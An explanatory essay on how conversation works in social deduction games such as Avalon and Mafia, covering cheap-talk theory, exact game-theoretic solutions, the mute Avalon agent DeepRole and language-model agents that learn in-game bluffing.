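# Why conversation matters in social deduction games, and how game-playing AI handles it

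## How Avalon is played and what its players use conversation for

In a social deduction game, players hold secret roles on opposing teams and try to work out who is on which team. Members of a small evil team know each other from the start, while each member of the larger good team knows only their own role. Mafia and its variant Werewolf, the card game *The Resistance: Avalon* and the video game *Among Us* all follow this pattern. The names of the sides vary (spies and resistance, werewolves and villagers, imposters and crewmates), but in each game the good players look for the traitors, who hide mostly by talking.

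AI researchers took up these games because players must work out who is on their side, a problem that chess and two-player poker lack. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) focuses on this problem, using Avalon to study it. Many later researchers chose the same game.

### The rules

Five players each draw a secret role card. Three are good and two are evil. The two evil players learn who their partner is. One of the good players is Merlin, who knows who both evil players are, and one of the evil players is the Assassin, who acts at the end of the game. The other two good players know only their own roles.

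The game lasts at most five rounds, each with one mission. A leader proposes a group of players to go on the mission, two in the first and third rounds and three in the others. All five players then vote on the proposal openly and simultaneously. If a majority rejects it, the next player becomes leader and proposes another group; after five rejections in one round, the evil team wins the game. If a majority approves, each member of the group secretly plays a success card or a fail card. Good players must play success, while evil players may play either and often have reason to play success early on to look trustworthy. A single fail card makes the mission fail, and everyone sees how many fail cards were played but not who played them.

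The evil team wins if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. The evil team wins if the guess is right, and otherwise the good team wins.

Games with more players add more roles. Percival, a good player, sees Merlin and an evil player called Morgana but doesn't learn which is which. The role table in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) also lists Mordred, an evil player whom Merlin cannot see. Serrino and colleagues counted at least 10^56 distinguishable situations that a player can face even in the basic five-player game, which is more than the number of positions in chess.

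The game's moves are proposals, votes and mission results, all of which go on the record. Players also talk freely around these moves, and the rules place almost no limits on this chat. According to Dized's *The Resistance*, an online version of the rulebook, players may say anything at any time. They may tell the truth about their role, lie about it or refuse to discuss it. They may not show their card or try to prove that they hold it by describing the picture. Otherwise, the three good players could prove their roles by showing their cards, and the game would end quickly.

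Mafia, or Werewolf, alternates between nights, when the evil team secretly picks a player to kill, and days, when the survivors argue and vote to eliminate a suspect. The group usually sees the role card of the player it votes out, as SockMafia's *How to play Mafia* explains, but has few other confirmed facts.

In Among Us, the good players walk around a map doing small tasks while an imposter tries to kill them unseen. Anyone who finds a body can call a discussion and a vote to eject somebody. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) points out that players can therefore test a claim about who was in which room against what they saw themselves, which Mafia players cannot do.

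In Avalon, players can't see who sabotaged a mission, but the votes and mission results stay public for the whole game, and any story a player tells has to fit them. Players are also never eliminated, which is why *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses Avalon rather than Werewolf to study how language-model agents behave in groups.

### What the talk is for

All the players see the same votes, but each good player also has a fact to share that the others lack, his own loyalty. If a two-player mission fails, a good member of that pair knows that his companion is evil, but he can only tell the others by talking. The other players then hear the two accuse each other.

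Players spend much of the conversation in Avalon trying to pool private knowledge of this kind, and much of the rest trying to undermine that effort. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 5,000 annotated utterances from a simplified Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin. Language models wrote nearly all of them, so they illustrate how talk can work but don't record how people play. In one scene, four players respond in different ways to the same public fact, the failure of a two-player mission. A good player cites the result to accuse an evil one, who deflects. The other good player can't make up his mind, and the second evil player avoids the subject by recommending himself as a future leader.

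Questions are at least as common as accusations in human play. In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2022) labelled 26,647 utterances from filmed games, nearly all of them One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf. They found 4,102 questions about a player's identity or behaviour, 3,499 accusations and 3,266 defences. Offers of evidence, calls for action and declarations of one's own role were much less common, and about four in ten utterances did none of these things. In Avalon, the natural question is about a vote, such as why a player approved a team with D on it. The player can easily invent an answer, but the others can then check it against that player's next vote.

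Players also use conversation to win votes. In a five-player game, with three good players and two evil ones, a majority is three. If both evil players approve a team that includes one of them, they need only one good player's vote to send it on the mission, so all three good players must reject it. If both evil players reject a team with no evil players, all three good players must approve it. The good players have to agree in both cases without knowing who their teammates are. Only two of the five missions are for two players, so the good team has to win at least one three-player mission, and the only safe group for that is all three good players. Since everyone votes at the same moment, players who want to coordinate have to do it beforehand, in the chat.

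Evil players use the same chat to plant false stories, sometimes without making any false statements. Saad and colleagues drew on theories of deception to list 37 tactics for speakers in Avalon. Several of the tactics they assign to evil players involve misleading with true statements, such as by being candid at the right moment or emphasising the wrong fact. The tactics for good players include honest mistakes and sincere false beliefs. Both sides can use nine defensive tactics, including self-justification, half-truths and vague filler. A listener who judges players only by whether their statements are true will therefore misjudge some players on both sides.

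A plausible argument can do more damage than a lie. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Assassin proposes swapping a good player on the team for an evil one, supposedly for balance and to draw the evil players out. A language model of that period, playing a loyal servant, agrees to the swap.

Merlin has the hardest speaking part. He knows who is evil, but if he simply tells his team, the Assassin will name him at the end. So he has to hint, perhaps by doubting one proposed team or mildly supporting another, and say nothing that an ordinary player could not have guessed. Lan and colleagues describe the general dilemma that sharing a clue builds trust but risks exposing the player who shares it. Wang and colleagues show a language model failing to stay hidden as Merlin. It objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin and that the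 team contained an evil player.

That Merlin lacked second-order reasoning, which means reasoning about what other players believe about you as well as what roles they have. Wang and colleagues tried to add it with an extra step before each speech, in which the model drafts what it wants to say, considers how players on each side would take it, and rewrites the draft. Listeners can also reason about a speaker's intent. Saad and colleagues have their investigator, a good player whose job is to find the evil pair, ask what a suspect wants him to believe and why.

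Human players also give themselves away as Merlin. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports on 20 six-player games. The good team completed three missions in 16 of them, and the Assassin then identified Merlin in nine of those 16. Guessing at random among the four good players would have found him in about four. Evil players who lied more often were also better at identifying Merlin, and Stepputtis and colleagues conjecture that Merlin gave himself away by correcting the lies. The sample is small, however, and Merlin's votes may have given him away as much as his words did.

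*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) stresses that good players also have reasons to deceive, because of the Assassin. Merlin pretends not to know who is evil, and an ordinary good player may pretend to know in the hope that the Assassin will guess them instead. Catching a player in a lie therefore does not prove that the player is evil.

### What an accusation is worth

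Economists call conversation under such rules cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty for sending, bind nobody and cannot be checked directly. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, which Avalon players cannot give about their roles because they are banned from showing their cards.

Cheap talk can still inform a listener when what the speaker wants the listener to believe depends on the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer who must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing by asking.

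In Avalon, the claim "I am good" should change nobody's mind, because good and evil players both want others to believe it. Wolitzky notes that full honesty is a stable outcome when speaker and listener want the same thing, and that talk is useless to both when their interests are directly opposed. An Avalon player hears from both kinds of speaker and does not know which is which. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a sensible listener starts from the literal meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?"

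A small calculation shows how useful the answer can be. Suppose the players are A, B, C, D and E, and C is good and has no special knowledge. Two of the other four are evil, so there are six possible evil pairs, and each of the four is evil with probability 1/2. A and B then go on a mission, and it fails with one fail card. They cannot both be good, so C can rule out the pair DE, which leaves AB, AD, AE, BD and BE. AB is still possible because, if both are evil, one of them may have played success to avoid suspicion.

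C's belief is the set of probabilities he assigns to these possibilities, given everything he has seen and heard. If he weights the five pairs equally, A and B are each evil with probability 3/5, because each appears in three pairs, and D and E are each evil with probability 2/5, because each appears in two. A careful player would also consider who voted for the team and how often two evil partners would produce exactly one fail card.

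Then A accuses B. Suppose, with invented figures, that A would do this with probability 0.2 if A and B are both evil, because he is reluctant to turn on his partner, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. C uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to multiply the weight of each pair by the probability of the accusation if that pair were evil, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

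| Evil pair | Belief before | Probability that A accuses B | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.053 |
| AD | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.237 |
| AE | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.237 |
| BD | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.237 |
| BE | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.237 |

Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain each player, C now puts A and B at about 0.53 each, down from 0.60, and D and E at about 0.47 each, up from 0.40. B looks slightly less suspicious despite A's accusation because C has learned only that A and B are probably not partners. If they aren't, one of them has an accomplice outside the mission, so some of the suspicion moves to D and E. C still can't tell which of A and B is more likely to be evil, because A would accuse B just as readily if A were the culprit and had a partner elsewhere.

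The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that a good speaker would make it divided by the probability that an evil speaker would. A good A makes this accusation with probability 0.9. An evil A makes it with probability 2/3, the average of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 over his three possible partners. The ratio is therefore 1.35. Before the accusation, the odds that A was good were 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 1.35 gives 0.9 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.47 that he is good. A ratio of 1 would have left C's opinion of A unchanged.

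The effect of A's accusation depends on how C expects evil players to talk. Suppose an evil A whose partner is D or E finds it awkward to accuse an innocent B, and does so with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The probability that A is evil then drops to about 0.44 and the probability that B is evil rises to about 0.63, so the same accusation now counts against B. C can learn from what players say only where good and evil players would speak differently, and C can be wrong about how evil players talk.

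Evil players can work this out too. In the original version, an evil A whose partner is B can see that accusing B lowers C's suspicion of them both. This second-order reasoning gives A a motive to do what C thinks he would avoid. As more evil players accuse their partners, the 0.2 in the table rises towards 0.9. Once it reaches 0.9, all five probabilities in the third column are equal and C learns nothing from the accusation.

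In practice, the chat can still carry some information because imitation takes skill. Clumsy liars contradict themselves or tell stories that the voting record doesn't support. Farrell and Rabin also note that real people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. How much information remains in the chat therefore depends on who is playing, not only on the rules.

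The failed mission was firmer evidence. Good players cannot play fail cards, so C could rule out DE altogether, and nothing anyone says can change that. A statement can't rule out a possibility in this way, because Avalon's rules let every player say anything. Votes are weaker evidence than fail cards, since an evil player can vote just as a good one would, although doing so may help a team with no evil players get approved. When a human or machine does well at one of these games, it is therefore fair to ask how much of that success came from the evidence in the moves and what the conversation added.

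## What conversation is worth in theory: exact solutions of Avalon

In theory, the conversation might add nothing. Suppose everyone ignores the chat. Players then have no reason to choose their words with care, and because what they say is unrelated to anyone's role, the others are right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Farrell and Rabin point out that a babbling equilibrium always exists, however closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. Even if Sally wants the job that suits her, her employer might never listen, and she might then say anything.

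Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. The same game usually has other equilibria in which talk does carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's, and finds that the speaker reports a range instead of an exact value. Suppose Sally wants to seem slightly more able than she is. The employer can't trust a precise claim, because she would inflate it. But if she can only claim to be "low", "middling" or "high", claiming the next level up may get her a job she can't handle, so she tells the truth. Talk has to become vaguer as the two sides' interests move further apart.

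The good players in Avalon could agree to talk in many different ways, and putting a value on their conversation requires finding the best one. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) finds it for several versions of the game.

### Planning against opponents who know the plan

Carminati and colleagues consider three versions of a game that have the same moves but different rules for communication. In the first, players send no messages. In the second, they broadcast messages simultaneously between moves, and everyone sees who sent what. The third adds a private channel between each pair of players, and the others can see that a message was sent but can't read it. The good team may use as many rounds of messages and as large a vocabulary as it likes.

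A hidden-role equilibrium is the joint plan that gives the good team its best chance of winning against evil players who know the plan and respond as well as possible. That chance is the value of the game. The evil players know the plan because the whole group is treated as having agreed, before the deal, how good players would behave, and two of them then drew evil cards.

This order seems harsh on the good team, but the reverse would let them identify the evil players in the first round of talk. If the evil players had to fix their strategy first, the good team could adopt the rule that every good player opens by announcing the same long random string. The evil players would have chosen their strategy without knowing the string, so they would almost certainly fail to produce it. In ordinary two-player games of pure conflict, the order of commitment makes no difference. Here, Carminati and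 colleagues prove that a good team that commits second and has private messages does as well as if all the roles were public. Real players can't use a passphrase because they would have to agree on it with the people they want to exclude.

The worked example is a version of matching pennies with five players, one of them secretly evil. All five choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the good team wins only if all five choices match.

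Without messages, the good players can do no better than choose at random, and they win one time in 16. Public messages don't help, because the evil player hears them too. If somebody says "everyone play 0", he plays 1. After any public discussion, he can work out which number the others are more likely to play and play the other one.

Private messages raise the value to 1/6. Imagine a trusted mediator who is always on the good side and whispers a number to each player. The mediator draws at random from 12 patterns: all zeros, all ones, and the ten patterns with exactly one odd number out. Suppose the evil player hears 0. Six equally likely patterns fit:

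- In four of them, some good player has a stray 1, and the good team has already lost.
- In one, everyone else also has 0, so the evil player must play 1 to win.
- In one, everyone else has 1, so he must play 0 to win.

He can't tell the last two apart, so whatever he does, the good team wins in one case out of six. With n players, the value is 1/2^(n−1) without private messages and 1/(n+1) with them. These values are equal for three players, and private messages matter more as the group grows.

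### The mediator and its replacement

The main result of *Hidden-Role Games* extends this trick to a whole class of games. Assume again that the players have a trusted mediator. At every step of the game:

1. Each good player privately reports what he knows.
2. The mediator recommends an action to every player, good or evil.
3. The good players do as the mediator recommends.

No conversation scheme can do better than this one, because a mediator with honest reports could simulate any discussion the good players would have had and tell them the resulting moves. Evil players may lie in their reports, but a report that no good player could have made exposes the liar, which keeps the number of useful lies manageable. The problem is then a game between the mediator and a single adversary who controls the evil team, and standard algorithms can solve this game exactly.

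A real game has no mediator, so the players must simulate one by exchanging messages. They calculate the mediator's recommendations using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let a group calculate something from everyone's secrets while each member learns only their own result. Between moves, they store the mediator's memory in pieces, one per player, which only a majority of players can put together. As long as more than half the players are good, the evil team can't read the memory or stop the calculation, except with a probability that the good team can make as small as it likes.

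The method needs private channels and an evil team that acts as one. Carminati and colleagues show that finding the value with only public messages is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their result assumes that opponents have unlimited computing power. Against ordinary opponents, players could encrypt their messages and read the result aloud, which would make public talk worth as much as private talk.

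### The values

The full game of Avalon is far too large to solve directly, but much of it can be ignored under optimal play. The mediator names a group for each mission and tells everyone to propose and approve it. Since the good players are a majority, the evil team can't prevent this, and voting no longer matters. In the five-player game, the mediator picks a trio and keeps sending it, or two of its members when the mission is for two, until a mission fails. Then it switches to another trio. If one of its first three trios contains only good players, at most two missions fail and the good team wins the other three.

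The table gives the good team's chance of winning. For five players, it also shows how often the good team completes three missions and how often the Assassin then finds Merlin. All values are for games in which players can send private messages.

| Special roles | Good team wins (5 players) | Three missions succeed | Assassin then finds Merlin | Good team wins (6 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
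| None | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.300 | – | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| Merlin | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 731/1782 ≈ 0.410 | 0.669 | 0.387 | 6543/12464 ≈ 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 99/340 ≈ 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 67/120 ≈ 0.558 | 0.905 | 0.383 | too large to solve |

In the five-player game without special roles, there are ten possible trios of good players and the mediator gets three tries, so it succeeds three times in ten. Conversation during the game adds nothing here, because the group could agree on a fixed list of three trios before the deal, and the good players could then propose and approve them in silence. The deal is random, so the list would contain the right trio three times in ten, which is the best that private messages can achieve.

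Adding Merlin gives the good team information to share. He reports the right trio to the mediator, and the two evil players can submit at most two false ones. The mediator has three tries, enough to test every reported trio, so the good team always wins the missions, and the Assassin has to guess among three players.

The blogger Ben (2017) had described a way to do this with pen and paper in *Mechanically Solving Avalon*. Each player secretly writes on a slip. Merlin lists the good players, the other good players write gibberish, and the evil players write what they like. The group shuffles the slips and follows one readable list at a time, moving to the next when a mission fails. The method doesn't work with three evil players, because they can write enough false lists to fail three missions.

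If Merlin kept his knowledge to himself, the good team would complete three missions in 3/10 of games using the silent list, and the Assassin would miss in 2/3 of those. The team would therefore win 1/5 of games, compared with 2/3 with the secret report, so Merlin's messages raise its chance of winning by at most 0.47. The gain may be smaller, because he could also give hints through his votes and proposals. Carminati and colleagues computed no value for Avalon without messages or with only public messages. Approximate strategies exist for the silent game, such as those of DeepRole, an agent built by Serrino and colleagues.

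Most of the gain from Merlin's report depends on hiding its author from the Assassin, as the shuffled slips do.

With two Mordreds, the good team wins with probability 5/18. Merlin can see neither evil player, but he raises the good team's chance above 1/5 by telling the mediator that he is Merlin. If he is player A, the mediator has only six possible good trios to consider instead of ten. It sends ABC, then ABD, then ABE, and has an even chance that one of them is the good trio. If ABC is right, the Assassin has three candidates for Merlin. If ABD or ABE is right, he can narrow the choice to A and B, who were on every team. The good team's chance is therefore (1/6)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/2), or 5/18. The evil players could also claim to be Merlin, but they would gain nothing by it.

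Carminati and colleagues show the same effect with public talk in a tiny game. Two good players and one evil player vote to choose one of themselves, and the good team wins if the chosen player is good. If the good cards are identical, the good team can win at most 2/3 of the time. If the two good cards have different labels and everyone is asked to declare theirs, the good team always wins. The evil player can only copy one of the two labels or declare none, so anyone who declares a unique label must be good. Ordinary good cards in a typical Avalon deck differ in this way, but players follow a strong convention not to exploit it.

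Some of these values were already known. In *Solving avalon with whispering*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) analysed a game in which any two players can communicate without the others finding out. He calculated the values by hand for five and six players, both without special roles and with Merlin alone, and the later computations match all four. In a follow-up, *Simplifying avalon*, Christiano (2018) remarked that many of the game's complexities become irrelevant when people play well enough. One of his shortcuts, which skips the two smallest missions, does not hold in the six-player games with Mordred, where it slightly changes the value because each extra proposal can reveal something about Merlin.

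The game's values with Mordred are strange fractions, and Carminati and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the optimal strategies will be "inscrutable to humans". Even the simple optimal strategies consist of reports, random draws and recommendations, with no arguments or accusations.

### Mafia with and without a detective

Mafia shows more plainly that the value of conversation depends on the players having something to report. In its simplest form, no good player knows anything beyond his own role. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved that the good team's best use of the day's discussion is then to choose whom to eliminate at random. All the players announce a random number at the same moment, and the total determines who is eliminated. The result is random as long as at least one player chooses his number randomly. No other conversation can do better, because the evil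 players can copy whatever the good ones do until they have a majority. In the paper's simulations of this strategy, the evil team needed only about 0.64 times the square root of the total number of players to win half the time, or 64 evil players in a town of 10,000.

If the town has a single detective, who learns one player's allegiance each night, the evil team needs to be a fixed share of the town to have a comparable chance, however large the town is. Braverman and colleagues describe a strategy in which the detective stays hidden while he collects names of confirmed good players. He then sends the encrypted list to the people on it and asks the town to eliminate him, which reveals his role and proves that the list is genuine. The people on the list now know each other, as the evil players do, and can steer the daily vote through a secret ballot.

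Without encryption, the detective has to wait until he can name more than half of the surviving players, because only a majority can safely act on a public list. He will often die first. Braverman and colleagues could guarantee only that this plan succeeds at least 1/108 of the time when the evil team is smaller than 1/72 of the town. With encryption, the evil team's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as its share of the town does.

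Those strategies gave only bounds on what a detective is worth. Brand's *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) gives the first provably optimal strategy for a game with a detective, for one detective and one evil player. The detective anonymously sends out a list of the other players in random order, encrypted so that the town can uncover only one name at a time. The town eliminates players from the front of the list while the detective investigates from the back, so the town never wastes a vote on the detective or on anyone he has cleared. With 101 players, the evil player's chance of winning falls from about 12% without a detective to about 1% with one, if the pattern in Brand's calculations holds at that size. The proof depends on there being only one evil player, because two could pose as a villager and the detective at the same time.

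Ordinary conversation is not enough to draw lots fairly. In the television game *The Traitors*, a relative of Mafia, players speak in turn, so if they picked a victim by adding up numbers they each called out, the last to speak could control the total. If everyone votes at random instead, the evil players can pile their votes on one victim without standing out. Knight (2026), in *Vote-Left*, proposes that everyone vote for the next surviving player in an agreed order, which requires no further talk once the order is set. Each player then receives one vote, the tie is broken at random, and anyone who votes differently is exposed and becomes the next target. Near the end, when punishment would come too late, the good players go back to voting at random. If the evil players collude, the good team is about four times as likely to win with this method as with random voting when there are three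 evil players, and at least 62 times as likely when there are four.

### Play among people

All these solutions assume perfect opponents. Their evil players never say anything a good player could not have said, so listening for contradictions or nervousness is useless. Human evil players make mistakes, and a good team that notices them can win more often than the computed value. A human good team can also do worse, because it has no mediator. In the six-player variants that Carminati and colleagues solved, the Assassin finds Merlin in about 25% to 30% of the games in which three missions succeed. In the small sample of human games from Stepputtis and colleagues, the Assassin did so in nine of 16. The two sets of games may not use the same roles, but people do seem to reveal Merlin far more often than they have to.

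Results from *The Traitors* suggest that talking helps the good team, though perhaps not much. Knight counted 89 televised seasons with an outright winner, and the evil team won 54 of them, or 61%. If players were eliminated at random, the evil team would win between 62.5% and 86.4% of the time, depending on the starting numbers of players. Knight thinks the discussions plausibly explain the gap. But the random-elimination model leaves out the show's shields, missions and recruitment of new traitors, which may explain part of it.

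The solutions also require every good player to know the plan and follow it. If only Merlin knows about the shuffled lists, his list of names is useless. Agents that learn to talk by playing against copies of themselves can have the same problem, because they may settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. Human Avalon players share English but usually have no prearranged conventions. Carminati and colleagues leave open how to find the best strategy for players who can only talk in public, a question they consider particularly important because people normally play that way.

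## DeepRole: strong Avalon play without conversation, and why its method stops there

DeepRole, an agent that Serrino and colleagues presented in 2019, plays Avalon well without joining the conversation. It sees only the proposals, the votes and the number of fail cards. It learned through self-play (games against copies of itself), without any human examples. On ProAvalon.com, where people play Avalon and talk in a text chat, it won more often than human players did in the same position.

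### Learning from regret

DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which researchers had already used to build programs that beat professional poker players. The program begins with an arbitrary strategy and plays against itself many times. After each pass through the game, it calculates, for every decision, how much better each available move would have done than the mixture of moves it used. This difference is the move's regret. It adds up the regrets from all passes so far, resets any negative total to zero, and then chooses moves in proportion to the totals.

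Suppose, with invented figures, that an evil player on a mission starts by playing success or fail with equal probability. Playing success would win 50% of games and playing fail would win 70%, so the mixture wins 60%. This gives fail a regret of 0.1 and success a regret of zero, so on the second pass the player always plays fail. By then the good players have changed their strategy and suspect anyone on a failed mission, so fail wins only 40% of games, while success would win 60%. The regret for success rises to 0.2 and that for fail stays at 0.1, so on the third pass the player plays success two times in three. The final strategy is an average over many such passes.

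The method is "counterfactual" because it weights the regret at each decision by how likely the deal and the other players' choices are to lead there, assuming that the player does everything he can to reach it.

In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as two-player poker, CFR's average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium. MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* describes the result as a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent. That guarantee does not extend to five players, because with more than two, CFR may never reach an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy can fail if the other players follow a different one. So Serrino and colleagues had to test whether CFR would work well in Avalon.

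### Sixty possible deals

Unlike poker, where only the cards are hidden, Avalon also has hidden moves, because nobody sees who played a fail card. DeepRole therefore organises its calculations around what an onlooker would see, and works out the hidden moves separately for each possible deal of roles. For example, if A and B go on a mission and one fail card appears, A must have played it in any deal where A is evil and B is good.

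The five-player game has 60 possible deals. Any of ten pairs of players could be evil, either member of the pair could be the Assassin, and any of the three good players could be Merlin. DeepRole's belief is a probability for each of these deals, which it calculates with a version of Bayes' rule:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × [1 if h is consistent with ρ, otherwise 0] × ∏ᵢ πᵢ(Iᵢ(h, ρ))

Here ρ is one of the deals and h is the public history of the game. The sign ∝ means that DeepRole rescales the results so that all 60 add up to 1. Before anyone has moved, b(ρ) is 1/60 for every deal.

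The product at the end has one factor for each of the five players. Each factor is the probability that player i would have made the moves he did, given Iᵢ(h, ρ), everything he would know if ρ were the true deal. DeepRole takes these probabilities from the strategy it calculated with CFR. For example, under that strategy an evil player might approve a certain group with probability 0.8 and a good player with probability 0.4. D's vote to approve would then double the weight of the deals in which D is evil relative to those in which he is good.

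The term in square brackets removes impossible deals. DeepRole needs it because it calculates each player's factor separately. In the failed mission, for example, consider a deal in which A and B are both good. Good players always play success, so DeepRole calculates each factor as if that player had played success, and neither factor reflects the fact that one of them must have played fail. The bracket sets the probability of this deal to zero, along with the other 17 deals in which both players are good, and leaves 42 deals.

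The belief is what an onlooker would hold without seeing any role cards. DeepRole can combine it with its own card when choosing a move. It can also use the belief to estimate how its moves look to the other players, a form of second-order reasoning that requires no words. Serrino told MIT News that after a two-player mission fails, the bot probably won't propose the same pair again, because the other players now distrust the pair.

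### Looking part of the way ahead

Avalon has too many possible continuations for DeepRole to follow each one to the end. Poker programs shrink their search by treating similar bets as the same move, since betting 105 chips is much like betting 104. This shortcut does not work in Avalon because moves such as approving and rejecting a mission are too different to group together. DeepRole instead looks ahead to the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the players' chances from there.

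Serrino and colleagues trained 45 of these value networks, one for each combination of successful missions so far (0, 1 or 2), failed missions so far (0, 1 or 2) and proposal number in the current round (first to fifth). Each network takes the current leader and the 60 probabilities as inputs and estimates the good team's chance of winning under each deal. DeepRole converts these estimates into a value for each player in each state of knowledge that player might have. There are 15 such states: one for an ordinary good player, six for Merlin (one for each evil pair he might see) and four for each of the two evil roles (one for each possible partner).

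Training ran backwards from the end of the game. CFR first solved randomly generated situations in the last stages, where it could calculate the outcome exactly, and the networks for those stages learned from the solutions. Those networks then supplied the estimates that CFR needed to solve situations one stage earlier. Each network had 120,000 situations for training and checking, and the process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores.

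In simulated games, Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with five simpler programs by adding each as the fifth player to groups of four. DeepRole usually won more often than the simpler programs, and it did so in every comparison where at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole. They also tested versions of DeepRole with parts removed, and the version that could not rule out impossible role assignments was the weakest.

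### Playing with people who could talk

On ProAvalon.com, the human players could chat freely and knew which players were bots. DeepRole neither read the chat nor wrote in it. *Friend or foe?* (Blum, 2019), an article from the MIT research centre involved in the work, calls the bot "mute". The table shows how often the fifth player's team won, depending on who that player was and who the other four were, with the number of results in brackets.

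| Fifth player's team | DeepRole with four humans | Human with four humans | DeepRole with four DeepRoles | Human with four DeepRoles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 60.0% (80) | 48.1% (1,675) | 46.9% (7,500) | 38.8% (1,451) |
| Good | 51.4% (37) | 40.3% (1,005) | 34.4% (4,500) | 25.6% (856) |
| Evil | 67.4% (43) | 59.7% (670) | 65.6% (3,000) | 57.8% (595) |

DeepRole won 60.0% of the 80 games it played with four humans, compared with 48.1% for a fifth human in its place. The 1,675 human results probably come from 335 games, each counted once per player, since exactly three-fifths of the results are for good players and the two teams' win rates add up to 100%.

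Part of DeepRole's lead over the humans came from the roles it was dealt. Evil players won more often in all four groups, and DeepRole happened to be evil in 54% of its games with four humans instead of the expected 40%. If it had been evil 40% of the time, with the same win rate in each role, it would have won about 57.8% of those games, and its lead would have fallen from 11.9 percentage points to 9.7. The standard error is almost 6 points, so a lead of that size could be luck.

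The results with four DeepRoles are much less likely to be luck, but they show only that DeepRole is better at silent Avalon, where being persuasive doesn't help. A human did 8.1 points worse than a fifth DeepRole in a game where no other player could read what he wrote.

Blum describes DeepRole's play as superhuman. Serrino and colleagues are more cautious because they could not measure the absolute skill of the people on the site, whom they describe as avid players.

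DeepRole's estimates of who is evil give better evidence that the moves are informative. Serrino and colleagues gave it the moves from all-human games, as an ordinary good player would have seen them. The probability it assigned to the true evil pair rose as the games went on, and rose faster in games with three successful missions. DeepRole had never trained on human play, yet the strategy it had learned was close enough to human behaviour to help it infer people's roles from their moves.

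These people had been talking, however. If the chat convinces a good player that B is evil, he votes against groups that include B, and DeepRole sees those votes. So some of what it learned from the moves may have come from conversations it couldn't follow.

DeepRole's lack of access to the chat may also have protected it, because evil players could not win its vote with a plausible story. Its silence probably aroused less suspicion than a human player's would have, because everyone knew that the bots didn't talk.

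The table also contains weak evidence that talking helps the good team. Good players won 40.3% of the all-human games and only 34.4% of the games among five DeepRoles. But the evil players also differed, and the human ones may have been easier to catch. Serrino and colleagues did not test a version of DeepRole that could read the chat, which would have measured the effect of the chat more directly.

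Some of DeepRole's moves are hard to interpret. In one game that a human player recorded with commentary, DeepRole was Merlin and voted against groups that it knew contained only good players. Serrino and colleagues think it did so to seem ignorant. *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) reports that DeepRole also voted this way as an ordinary good player, when everyone could already tell who was evil. These votes had nothing left to hide, and each one risked letting a bad group through later. The paper also reports that good DeepRoles occasionally rejected the fifth proposal of a round, although the evil team wins if a majority rejects it.

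### Why search has trouble with speech

Kleiman-Weiner, one of DeepRole's creators, told MIT News that people might have expected such games to require complicated communication strategies. But Serrino called language "definitely the next frontier". The argument that DeepRole's method can't handle language has five premises, some stronger than others.

First, CFR needs a list of moves because it keeps a separate regret for each one. A leader choosing two of five players for a mission has ten options. A speaker choosing 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible strings. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason CFR cannot be applied directly to free conversation.

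Most of these strings are nonsense, though, and many of the others mean the same thing, so a program might manage with a much shorter list. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) describes Deep Wolf, an agent for five-player Werewolf that picks from sentences people had used in the same role. Its developers collected about 300 sentences per role and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 100. A value network estimates the chance of winning after each sentence, and the agent says the one with the highest estimate.

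Xu and colleagues had a language model write the list. The model plays Werewolf against itself, suggesting several different things to say at each turn. A second program groups suggestions with similar meanings, and CFR treats each group as a single move. Further training teaches the language model to favour the kinds of statement that did well, and the cycle starts again with a wider range of suggestions. In the first cycle, some evil players gave away their role. In later cycles, evil players learned to pose as the Seer, Werewolf's detective, and invent investigation results.

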